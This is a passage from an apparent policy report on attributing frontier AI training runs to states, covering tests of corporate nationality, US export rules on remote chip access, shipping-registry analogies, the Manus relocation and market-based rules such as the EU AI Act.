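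A run with no developer is possible in principle. Kryś and colleagues found in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised, though some start-ups were aiming for that. Such a run would have no home state or coordinating state, so it could be attributed only to the states hosting the compute. If its 3×10^26 FLOP were spread evenly over 40 countries, each would host 7.5×10^24 FLOP, and the run would meet a 10^26 threshold only if the test counted the compute of the whole run.

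The total computation used in a run that recruits strangers might be easy to find, since the project has to publish what it is doing, but dividing that total among countries would be harder. Lidin and colleagues could count Covenant-72B's participants only approximately, because the blockchain identifies accounts, which can change hands. Account numbers also do not reveal where the chips are. Governments could require whoever publishes the software and starts the run to collect each participant's location. Otherwise, they would have to report the computation in a separate, unattributed category, as they do with shipping fuel.

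## Counting firms by where they are headquartered or controlled

Under the nationality rule, a Chinese developer's training run on rented chips in Malaysia counts towards China. Governments that use this rule don't have to locate the computation or divide it among states, but they have to agree on which state a company belongs to.

### Four tests of corporate nationality

A company's place of incorporation is the state under whose law its founders registered it. Anyone can look this up in a public register, but it may have little to do with where the company operates, since founders can register a company in a state where it has no staff, customers or machines.

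The seat of management is the place where senior executives make the main decisions. A firm cannot choose it for convenience as easily as a place of registration, but it is also harder to prove, especially if the board meets by video and the chief executive divides the year between two offices.

Under a majority-ownership test, a company belongs to the state whose residents hold more than half of its shares. This can require tracing shares through several layers of funds and holding companies, and there may be no state whose residents hold a majority.

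The ultimate-parent test follows the chain of ownership up to the company at the top and gives every subsidiary that company's nationality. This prevents a developer from changing its nationality just by setting up a subsidiary abroad. But the test is incomplete, because one of the other tests has to determine the parent's nationality.

### The Barcelona Traction case

International law traditionally assigns a company the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. The leading case is *Barcelona Traction*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1970. Barcelona Traction was a holding company, registered in Toronto in 1911, whose subsidiaries supplied electricity in Catalonia. In 1948 a Spanish court declared it bankrupt. Belgium later sued Spain on behalf of the shareholders, arguing that Belgians owned about 88% of the shares.

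The Court held, by fifteen votes to one, that Belgium had no right to bring the claim. Spain's alleged wrong was against the company, which was Canadian because its founders had registered it under Canadian law and its registered office had been in Canada for more than 50 years. The Court acknowledged that some governments also require management or ownership on their territory before they take up a company's case, but it found that states had not generally accepted any such test.

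The Court also worried that letting shareholders' states sue would create confusion, because shares in a large company are spread across many countries and often change hands. An ownership test for AI developers would have a similar weakness, since trades on a stock exchange could change a developer's home state during a training run.

The judgment concerns diplomatic protection, a state's right to seek redress for harm to its nationals. It doesn't determine which state should be responsible for a company's training runs, so governments can use a different test in a pledge. The case also shows a drawback of relying on incorporation, because Canada, the state entitled to act for the company, pressed Spain for several years and then stopped.

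In 2006 the International Law Commission proposed an exception to the incorporation test in its draft articles on diplomatic protection. Under this exception, a company belongs to another state if foreigners control it, it has no substantial business where it is registered, and its management and financial control are both in that other state.

### The four tests applied to ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, is headquartered in Beijing, but its parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands. In 2023 TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, told the US Congress that global institutional investors owned 60% of ByteDance, its founder 20% and its employees 20%. Suppose a ByteDance subsidiary registered in Singapore trains a model under the direction of managers in Beijing.

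| Test | Home state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Singapore | The subsidiary's registration |
| Seat of management | China | The managers in charge are in Beijing |
| Majority ownership | Possibly none | The investors come from many countries |
| Ultimate parent | Cayman Islands or China | The parent's registration and headquarters are in different places |

Attributing the run to the Cayman Islands would make little sense, because a territory with fewer than 100,000 people would have to supervise one of the world's largest AI developers. The run might even be counted in the United Kingdom's total, since the islands are a British territory. The International Law Commission's exception might not help, because ByteDance's management is in China but its financial control may be spread among international investors.

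The ownership test could also assign a company to different states depending on whether it counts votes or equity. Founders often hold shares with extra votes, so a founder with 20% of the equity may control a company.

The headquarters of the ultimate parent is the most useful of these tests for a pledge. It identifies the people who can start or cancel a training run, and setting up a new subsidiary doesn't change the result. Companies can still dispute where their headquarters are, or move them to get a different result.

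### Which company counts

The companies involved in a training run can have different nationalities. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. If one of those customers trained a model there, the run would be attributed to China when counting by developer and to Singapore when counting by operator.

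The developer is usually the best firm to count, because it decides what to train, how much computation to use and which tests to run. The operator can stop the machines and knows how many chips the customer has booked, but it usually doesn't know what the model can do. The chip owner may be a bank or leasing company that has never seen the equipment.

Investors' nationality is the least suitable basis for attributing a firm to a state. OpenAI's investors include Microsoft, Japan's SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX, so attributing by investor would divide an OpenAI training run among at least three states, even though none of these investors necessarily has the power to stop it.

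National shares also depend on which of a project's companies are counted. In Richardson and colleagues' study of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, American companies' share of the investment in AI projects is 56% if only operators count and 93% if any role counts, such as supplying hardware or money.

### What operators offer their home governments

Even if a training run counts towards the developer's home state, the data centre operator's home state may have power over it. Richardson and colleagues call the operator a "jurisdictional hook", meaning a legal basis for a government to make claims over a data centre abroad. A government could order its operators to keep records, check developers' promises about their use of computing power, or enforce its regulations. Laws in the United States and China already require their companies to hand over data on request, wherever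 they store it.

To estimate how common such hooks are, Richardson and colleagues asked the AI search tool Perplexity the same question about computing projects in each of 193 countries. Where it found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They reviewed all the data by hand and found projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in existing and planned investment. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. They assigned each company the nationality of the country where it had its headquarters.

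American operators account for 48% of the total investment in the study and 75% of the investment with an identified operator. Fuller data on China would probably lower the American share. The study also predates Stargate UAE and much of the growth in Johor.

The study combines its result with an estimate from Synergy Research Group that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the remaining 46%, the share within reach of American law is:

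0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

This total combines two different measures. Synergy's figure comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that big cloud companies use, while the study's 48% is a share of investment in projects of many kinds. The total isn't very sensitive to the 48%, though, because most of the total comes from data centres in the United States. If American companies operated only 30% of foreign capacity, it would still be 68%.

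A legal claim to 76% of the world's capacity is much less than control of it. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate with host states before using its operators in this way. China's position is weaker because its companies operated only about 1% of the investment outside China, though the study probably misses some of their projects.

### The American rule on remote access

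The American export control rule of 19 November 2026 restricts chip supplies to foreign data centres based on their customers' nationality. It is a useful working example of attribution by headquarters, though it doesn't count training runs or hold China responsible for them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that its export rules did not cover cloud computing services, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule brings remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

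The main provision is in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips are going to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Country Group D:5 consists of countries under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS decides applications case by case.

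Under this test, the Singapore subsidiary of a company headquartered in Beijing is a restricted customer. The Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker appears to be one too, because its own headquarters are in China. An export control can cover both subsidiaries, but a pledge that used the same wording to count training runs could attribute the Shanghai subsidiary's runs to both China and Germany. The pledge would need to choose between the subsidiary's headquarters and the parent's.

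#### The threshold and linked data centres

A volume of computing power is significant if its aggregate total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16), and roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* rounds this to 750 H100s and puts the equivalent at about 330 B200s.

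TPP measures chip speed, while a threshold for training runs measures total computation. At the rate assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only a little over a year to reach 10^25. The American threshold is therefore low enough to prevent most unlicensed frontier training at a single site, but a patient customer could still train a fairly large model.

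The limit also applies across linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer who rented 700 H100s at each of ten sites would be below the threshold at every site, but would have more than nine times the threshold in total if the sites counted as linked. A single cloud company's connected sites would probably count. It is less clear whether ten unrelated data centres would count if the customer's own software exchanged updates between them only every few hundred batches.

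A supplier also cannot avoid the rule by selling to an intermediary. TechPowerUp gives the example of a cloud reseller that trains models for a Chinese firm. If a data centre takes on Chinese customers above the threshold after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must then get a licence.

#### Exceptions and the five named countries

The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, which social media companies and online shops use to choose what to show each user. According to TechPowerUp, anything that generates text, images, video or code falls outside this exception. ByteDance could rent a large cluster to recommend videos, but the data centre would need a licence if ByteDance used the same chips to train a chatbot. The rule covers customers because of where they are headquartered, but the data centre also has to know what they use the chips for.

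Data centres may "face future export restrictions" if they keep serving existing Chinese customers above the threshold without getting a licence within the 90 days. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's statements about the legality of past arrangements open to challenge.

A separate provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that monthly reports are filed. The provision therefore applies by territory, with an exemption based on company nationality.

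The rule still does not cover some Chinese use of American chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Counting training runs by company nationality would attribute any runs there to China.

### Ownership thresholds

The headquarters test doesn't specify how much of a company a foreign parent must own, but other rules set a percentage. In September 2025 BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extended restrictions on companies on certain American blacklists to any business in which those companies held at least 50%. The rule adds together the stakes of listed companies, so stakes of 30% and 25% are enough.

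The affiliates rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns 60% of a second company, which owns 60% of a third, the restrictions cover all three, even though the listed company's economic interest in the third is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6). BIS suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. It was due to apply again from 10 November 2026 unless the government extended the suspension.

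In September 2025, the American AI developer Anthropic barred customers controlled by companies from places where it doesn't sell its products, including China. The ban covers any business that such companies own more than 50% of, directly or indirectly, wherever it operates. Anthropic was concerned that these companies might have to share data or cooperate with their governments' intelligence services.

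The difference between "at least 50%" and "more than 50%" matters for a joint venture, such as an AI developer headquartered in Singapore and owned half by a Chinese company and half by a Singaporean one.

| Test | Does it cover the developer? |
|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | Only if the Chinese company counts as the ultimate parent |
| Affiliates rule, when in force | Yes, if the Chinese company is on one of the lists |
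| Anthropic's bar | Not by percentage, but possibly if the Chinese company has control |

The affiliates rule targets particular companies, so Chinese ownership alone isn't enough to trigger it. Anthropic's bar is closer to what a pledge would need because it concerns where the owners are headquartered. But an ownership percentage is only a proxy for control. A partner with 40% may appoint the chief executive and supply all the engineers even though the partner with 60% provides only money.

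### The argument for the nationality rule

Supporters of the nationality rule can argue that the home state is where a developer's executives decide how large a training run will be, how much safety testing it needs and when to release the model. The home government can question those executives, demand internal documents and fine the company. It can do so before the run starts, and it keeps these powers if the developer moves the run from Malaysia to Norway. The home state is therefore well placed to keep a promise about testing or reporting, which is the kind of promise a host state is least able to keep.

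Renting chips abroad also wouldn't remove a run from the home state's total. To do that, a developer would have to change its ownership or move its headquarters, which is generally much harder than choosing a different data centre.

The location of staff provides weaker support for the ultimate-parent test. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its ultimate parent, Alphabet, is in California. The British government could question many of the people who build Google's models, even though the test would count their work towards the United States. A pledge could deal with this by requiring the subsidiary's state to help gather information.

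Profits are a weak reason to assign training runs to a company's home state, since multinationals often book profits in low-tax countries and their shareholders may live anywhere. Even a home state that does receive the profits benefits from the training without necessarily being able to control it.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the home state can't enforce its rules abroad, because it can't send inspectors into a foreign data centre without the host's consent. A developer could hide a training run there or understate its size to the home government.

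American export controls suggest how difficult enforcement abroad can be. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China, which is about 1.5 million chips at a kilowatt each. They point out that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Part of this gap has innocent explanations, since China records where goods were made rather than where they last shipped from, and the figures include ordinary servers.

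However, the United States was trying to control what foreign companies did with American goods. A home state supervising its own developers has an easier task, because it can punish executives and seize assets at home. The Chinese government could demand copies of ByteDance's foreign leases without inspecting any data centres. Host states could then check the developer's figures against the operators' bills. The greater danger is that a home government would rather not know what its companies are doing abroad, in which case other governments would need the host's records to find out.

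Joint ventures raise a different problem, because a company with two equal owners may have no ultimate parent. Companies face the same difficulty when they report their greenhouse gas emissions. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used accounting standard, allows them to count an operation's emissions either in proportion to their ownership or in full if they control it.

Suppose companies from two states each own half of a developer that trains a model with 1.6×10^26 FLOP. Dividing the run by ownership gives each state 8×10^25 FLOP, which would fall below the threshold of a pledge covering runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. Such a pledge should therefore apply its threshold to the whole run, as it should when a run is spread over several countries. Attribution by control would assign the whole run to the state of the partner that directs the training. This is better for a pledge about testing,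 because one government is clearly responsible. If neither partner is in charge, the run could be attributed to the state where the venture itself is headquartered.

Companies may also receive conflicting orders from their home and host states. In the 1960s the US Treasury ordered the American manufacturer Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers for delivery to China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, and in 1965 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment of a temporary administrator to carry out the contract, even though Fruehauf owned about two-thirds of the subsidiary.

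Different limits on training need not cause such a conflict. If the home state allows runs up to 10^26 FLOP and the host only up to 10^25, the developer can comply with both by staying within the lower limit. Demands for information are harder to reconcile with the host's laws. China's Data Security Law, for example, forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A foreign developer that trained there might be unable to show its own government the records of the run. A pledge could avoid this by requiring the host government to approve the transfer in advance or send the records itself.

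## Companies that change domicile, and the genuine link in shipping law

The nationality rule works only if a developer cannot easily change its home state. A shipowner can easily change a ship's nationality, because it comes from a register and switching registers takes some paperwork. Governments have argued since the 1950s about whether a ship needs a real connection to the country whose flag it flies. A pledge on AI would raise the same question about a developer's connection to its home state.

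### Flags of convenience

The state that registers a ship is its flag state and has the main responsibility for enforcing safety, pollution and labour rules on board. Some countries register only ships owned by their own citizens or companies. An open registry also accepts foreign owners, who pay a fee and need little other connection with the country. Critics call these registries' flags "flags of convenience".

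The three largest registries are all open. UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, puts the capacity of Liberia's ships on 1 January 2026 at 447 million deadweight tons (the weight of cargo, fuel and supplies a ship can carry), Panama's at 350 million and the Marshall Islands' at 318 million (*Maritime and other transport*, 2026). Together the three registries account for about 45% of the world fleet's 2.5 billion tons.

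Most owners of ships under open flags are based in other countries. Greek owners have the largest fleet, at 397 million tons, followed by Chinese owners with 377 million and Japanese owners with 243 million. Yet only 789 ships fly the Greek flag, while about 5,400 fly Liberia's, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, by the German shipping institute ISL.

Owners choose open registries partly to save money, since these registries typically charge little tax on shipping income and allow crews from any country. Service also matters, and The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) attributes the growth of the largest registries to round-the-clock support, predictable prices and good inspection records.

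Open registries are not necessarily lax. The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, scores flag states on 19 criteria. Container News' *ICS releases 2025–2026 Flag State Performance Table* reports that the five largest open registries have at most one negative mark each. The association's members use these flags, but its scores rely partly on port authorities' inspection records.

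### The genuine link and the *Saiga* case

Article 91 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (*UNCLOS*) lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships, but requires a "genuine link between the State and the ship," which it does not define.

The International Court of Justice applied a similar idea to a person's nationality in the *Nottebohm* case (1955). Friedrich Nottebohm, a German businessman, had lived in Guatemala since 1905. In October 1939 he became a citizen of Liechtenstein, where he had hardly lived, and lost his German nationality. Guatemala later seized his property, and Liechtenstein sued on his behalf. The Court held that Guatemala did not have to recognise his new nationality for this purpose because he had no real connection with Liechtenstein, which left no state able to bring his claim.

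A year later the International Law Commission proposed a similar condition for ships, under which other states would have to recognise a ship's nationality only if there was a genuine link between the ship and its flag state. The governments that negotiated the 1958 Convention on the High Seas kept the requirement for a genuine link but did not make recognition depend on it. The 1982 convention did the same.

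This history was decisive in the leading case, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2)* (1999). In 1997 Guinea arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that had been supplying fuel to fishing boats off the Guinean coast. The ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a small Caribbean state, but had a Cypriot owner, a Scottish manager, a Swiss charterer and a Ukrainian crew. Guinea argued that it could ignore the flag because Saint Vincent had no authority over the owner or operator. Saint Vincent replied that a local company represented the owner and that surveyors acting for Saint Vincent checked the ship at least once a year.

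The Tribunal rejected Guinea's argument, holding that the link requirement exists to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively and gives other states no grounds for challenging a registration. A state with clear evidence of poor supervision can report it to the flag state, which must investigate and, if appropriate, act. A weak link therefore has few consequences, because the complaint goes to the same government that was failing to supervise the ship.

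The genuine link requirement does not automatically apply to companies. In *Barcelona Traction*, the International Court of Justice found no analogy with *Nottebohm*. If governments want developers to have a genuine link with their home state, they will have to write that requirement into the pledge.

In 1986, states tried to define the genuine link for ships in a UN convention on ship registration. It would have required the flag state or its citizens to take part in owning or crewing the ship. The convention could take effect only if forty states with at least a quarter of the world's tonnage joined, and too few did. Treves, a judge at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, calls it "ill-fated". Much of the tonnage it needed was in open registries, which had the least reason to join.

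### Port inspections

Coastal states found a remedy in inspecting foreign ships in port, regardless of flag. Inspectors check the ships against international standards and detain unsafe ones until the owner fixes the problem. Regional groups of port authorities, such as the Paris group for Europe and the North Atlantic and the Tokyo group for the Asia-Pacific, also rank flags on white, grey and black lists according to their ships' detention records. A poor ranking brings more inspections, which gives owners a reason to avoid that flag and the registry a reason to improve.

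Port inspections put pressure on Panama that the genuine-link requirement had not. Panama is on the Paris group's grey list and the Tokyo group's white list, according to Lloyd's List, a shipping news service. Panama found that bulk carriers, general cargo ships and tankers more than 15 years old accounted for over 70% of detentions of its ships between 2023 and mid-2025, and then introduced age limits.

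However, inspectors can board only ships that enter their ports, and some ships fly a flag without a valid registration. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) describes work at the International Maritime Organization on voluntary registration guidelines, partly to deal with this fraud.

A data centre is the closest equivalent of a port for AI, because the host state can inspect the machines regardless of the tenant's nationality. A market state can also set conditions for selling the finished model.

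### Manus's move to Singapore

Manus, whose AI agent carries out tasks such as coding and market research, is the best-documented case of an AI company changing domicile. Crellin (2026) notes in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* that the company builds no model of its own and runs its software on Western ones. A pledge on frontier training would therefore have applied to little of its work. But the case gives some idea of how a government may respond when an AI company leaves.

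Chambers' *Offshore shell onshore roots jurisdiction in the Meta Manus transaction*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, traces Manus's move from China to Singapore and its sale to Meta. Engineers at a Beijing company founded in April 2022 built the early version of Manus, and a Singapore company with a similar name followed around 2023. Manus launched in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. In July, Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. On 29 December it announced that it was joining the American company Meta. Press reports put the price at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

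The Manus deal was formally an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one, but China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would assess the deal under several Chinese laws, including those on technology exports and outbound investment. In March the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had advised two Manus executives not to leave China, though the ministry said it was not aware of this. On 27 April the Chinese government prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to cancel it, according to Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026).

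Chambers notes that the order referred to the "Manus project" rather than to shares in a particular company. This suggests that officials treated Manus as one continuous business that had started in China, wherever it is now registered. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, similarly explains that Chinese regulators consider where a company developed its core technology and which places its key staff, data and research are connected to. Both accounts are lawyers' reconstructions, since the order itself gave no reasons.

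Meta then separated its data systems from Manus's, Stan reported in June in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) put the planned buyback at $2 billion and reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August Manus told its users that the separation was necessary to "comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", according to eNCA (2026).

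By October Manus was operating independently again. Its parent company had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital and joined by the Chinese technology company Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

China had asserted jurisdiction over the sale, but that did not commit it to counting Manus's work as Chinese.

### Why AI companies move

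Manus seems to have moved mainly for capital. According to Crellin, the move got around American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on start-ups' transfers of intellectual property and capital abroad. So regulation was part of the motive, though not regulation of training. Critics cited by The Edge Singapore thought the purpose was to make a sale easier. Other Chinese technology companies have moved to Singapore while keeping operations in China, a practice that China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta’s Deal Falls Through* (2026) calls "Singapore-washing".

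In another restructuring, a joint venture took over TikTok's American business in January 2026 because a 2024 American law would otherwise have barred the app from the market. American investors hold the majority, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. ByteDance did not change domicile, so the deal did not affect which state its AI training would be attributed to.

Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* reports that China's securities regulator is encouraging companies to list in Hong Kong directly instead of through an offshore holding company. A developer that did so would be both registered and managed in China, which would remove the kind of ambiguity that ByteDance's Cayman Islands parent creates.

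Tax has more often led technology companies to set up subsidiaries than to move their headquarters. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes how Ireland attracted technology companies by presenting itself as a low-tax, low-regulation base within the European Union. An American company's Irish subsidiary would still count towards the United States under the ultimate-parent test.

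None of these companies restructured to escape a limit on training. Lancieri and colleagues think companies seldom relocate to evade regulation, even when they deliver their products online, partly because governments can respond by extending their laws to conduct abroad. But past behaviour is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a strict cap on training, because no government has yet imposed one.

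A pledge should not depend on proving why a developer moved. The company can always cite investors or tax, and its old home government loses the same powers whatever the real reason was.

### A link test for developers

A pledge could require a developer to have real links with a state before that state counts as its home. Suppose a developer in state A registers a new parent company in state L, while a second developer moves most of its operations from A to state M.

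| Link | What the home state should have | Shell parent in L | Real move to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior management | The executives who can start or cancel a training run | Two hired directors with no say over training | The chief executive and research leadership |
| Research staff | More of the staff who design and run training than any other state | None | 800 of 1,000 |
| Control of the weights | The people who can authorise copying, release or deletion | None | The security team |
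| Assets | Enough money and property to make a fine effective | A small bank account | Most of the company's cash and equipment |
| A regulator able to enforce | An agency that can demand documents, question staff and impose penalties | None | Depends on M |

The test uses the people who control the weights because the weights file is easy to move. Assets matter because a government cannot collect a large fine from a company that has no assets in its territory.

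The shell in L fails every part of the test. But a pledge also has to specify which state the development counts towards instead. If governments only refused to recognise L as the home state, the developer might have none, much as Nottebohm was left without a state to bring his claim. The simplest solution is to keep counting the developer's work towards A until another state passes the test. A company that starts out with a shell parent has no previous home state, so its development could count towards the state with which it has the most links.

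The second developer has really moved, so its future training runs should count towards M. Any run already under way should stay in A's total, or the developer could leave halfway through to avoid A's limit. If M has made the same pledge but has no capable regulator, A could keep counting the developer during a handover, but only a short one, because A would be responsible for executives and researchers it could no longer question. If M has made no pledge, the developer has escaped the limit, because the link test only prevents a company from escaping without really moving.

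Manus would be a harder case. At the end of 2025 its headquarters and core team were in Singapore, and it had no model weights of its own to control, so most of its links were to Singapore. Yet China was able to stop the sale. China's apparent approach also considers where the technology originated, which makes sense for a government trying to keep technology at home. It would suit a pledge less well, because a developer would remain tied to the country where it started even after everyone who could answer a regulator's questions had left.

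### Objections to the comparison with shipping

Frontier developers are much easier to track than merchant ships because there are few of them, and journalists would notice if one re-registered in another country. The world has about 116,000 merchant ships of at least 100 gross tons, and UNCTAD notes that the true owners of smaller vessels are not always known.

A link test is easy to apply to so few developers, but it is still needed. The ordinary tests of corporate nationality give different answers even for ByteDance, one of the best-known companies in the world. Each case also matters more when there are few developers. One ship among 116,000 that escapes proper supervision does not make the rest of the fleet less safe, but one such developer among ten could be training the most capable model.

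Another objection is that frontier developers cannot easily move the capital, chips and staff they depend on. Manus moved within months, but it had about a hundred employees and trained no frontier models. Lancieri and colleagues argue that evading regulation costs most for companies with large physical assets in a country and least for those selling something easy to copy and deliver online.

A frontier developer has features of both. It may own data centres that it cannot move, but their location does not matter under the nationality rule. It could keep using them from a new headquarters abroad. Researchers are harder to replace and may not want to emigrate. Real moves are therefore likely to be rare, but a developer can set up a foreign shell parent without moving anyone.

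Home states can also block an exit, but the Manus case does not clearly show this. China acted nine months after Manus had closed its Chinese offices, and its order cancelled the sale to Meta rather than the move to Singapore. Cancelling a sale is also difficult once the companies have begun to merge. Chambers questions whether anyone can completely delete data that the companies have already shared. If Manus had trained a frontier model, Meta could also have kept a copy of the weights, so China would have needed to act before the sale closed.

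A home government may not want to stop a company from moving its domicile abroad. Governments usually intervene to keep valuable technology and skilled people at home, and setting up a shell parent abroad moves neither. A government that has promised to cap its developers' total training may even welcome the move, because its total would fall while the researchers stayed. The other governments in the pledge would need the genuine link test to stop it from claiming the reduction.

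## Counting models by where they are offered to users

Under the market rule, a model counts towards every state where its developer offers it to users, regardless of where the company is based or where the chips are. A developer can move its headquarters or training runs, but not its customers. The rule resembles consumption-based emissions accounting, which attributes emissions to the state where goods are consumed.

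### Offers, use and effects

A state could count a model because a company placed it on the market there, because residents use it, or because it has effects there. A developer places a model on the market by, for example, opening accounts for people in the country and taking their payments. Residents can use a model with or without the developer's consent, and its effects can reach people who have never heard of it.

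Suppose a developer blocks visitors from state E, but a resident gets in through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes the connection through a server abroad. A company in state F also builds a legal-advice app on the same model and sells it in E. The developer may never have dealt with anyone in E.

| Test | Chatbot reached through a VPN | Foreign app built on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Placed on the market in E | No, if the developer seriously tries to block E | Depends on whether supplying the app's maker counts as supplying E |
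| Used by residents of E | Yes | Yes, though the developer may not know |
| Has effects in E | Only if something happens there as a result | Yes, once people act on the advice |

Counting models by where people use them can produce odd results. People in China use VPNs to reach American chatbots that the developers don't offer there and the Chinese authorities block. This method would count those models towards China, even though it has already done about as much as a state can to keep them out.

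Counting models by where they have effects is even broader. A trading firm in New York could use a model to move prices in Jakarta, so nearly every frontier model would count towards nearly every state. Effects are a reasonable basis for jurisdiction over a particular harm, but they work poorly for listing which models belong to which state.

Placing on the market is the most workable test for a pledge, because the developer controls where it sells and usually publishes a list of supported countries. The test needs a safeguard against sham exclusions, such as blocking E's internet addresses while accepting its bank cards. In *Pammer* (2010), a consumer law case on a similar problem, the EU's Court of Justice held that a website does not target a country merely because people there can open it. The court looked for other signs, such as the language, the currency and paid advertising aimed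 at foreign customers.

### How the EU AI Act applies the rule

Article 2 of the EU AI Act applies the Act to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and wherever the model was trained. If E in the five-state example were an EU member, the developer would have duties under the Act even though its parent, its subsidiary and the chips were all elsewhere.

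A company places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include downloads and APIs as ways to do this. The Commission's *General FAQ* also counts some purely internal use, if the process that uses the model is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

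The Act has a wider test for AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models. The Act also covers a foreign system if someone uses its output in the EU. A Brazilian firm that screened job applicants for a German employer could come under the Act even if it never sold its software in Europe.

Freshfields explains that when a foreign company builds an app on someone else's model and sells it in the EU, the model's developer generally has the duties for the model. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU, those duties pass to the app's maker. That maker may be a small company that knows little about how the model was trained.

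All developers covered by these provisions must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before release, except for some smaller open-source models. The representative is a local contact for officials and has no authority over the developer's research staff or chips.

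The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Office can demand documents, get access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

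The Commission can also withdraw or recall a model, or restrict its sale. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said so publicly in September 2026, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU threatens AI providers with model recall") (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission would not comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU, which is the basic information required to count models by market.

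So far, reported enforcement has consisted mostly of requests for information. The AI Office sent the first formal ones on 24 August, and Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have appointed a representative by then. The office is also small for the job. Only 40 of its 140 staff members work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

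### China, California and New York

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A model that ByteDance trained in Malaysia would come under the measures once Chinese consumers could use it, while a model trained in Beijing only for export would not. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

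California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Unlike the state's market-based AI laws, it doesn't specify where the training or the users must be. California would still need some connection with a company, such as an office or customers in the state, to enforce the law against it.

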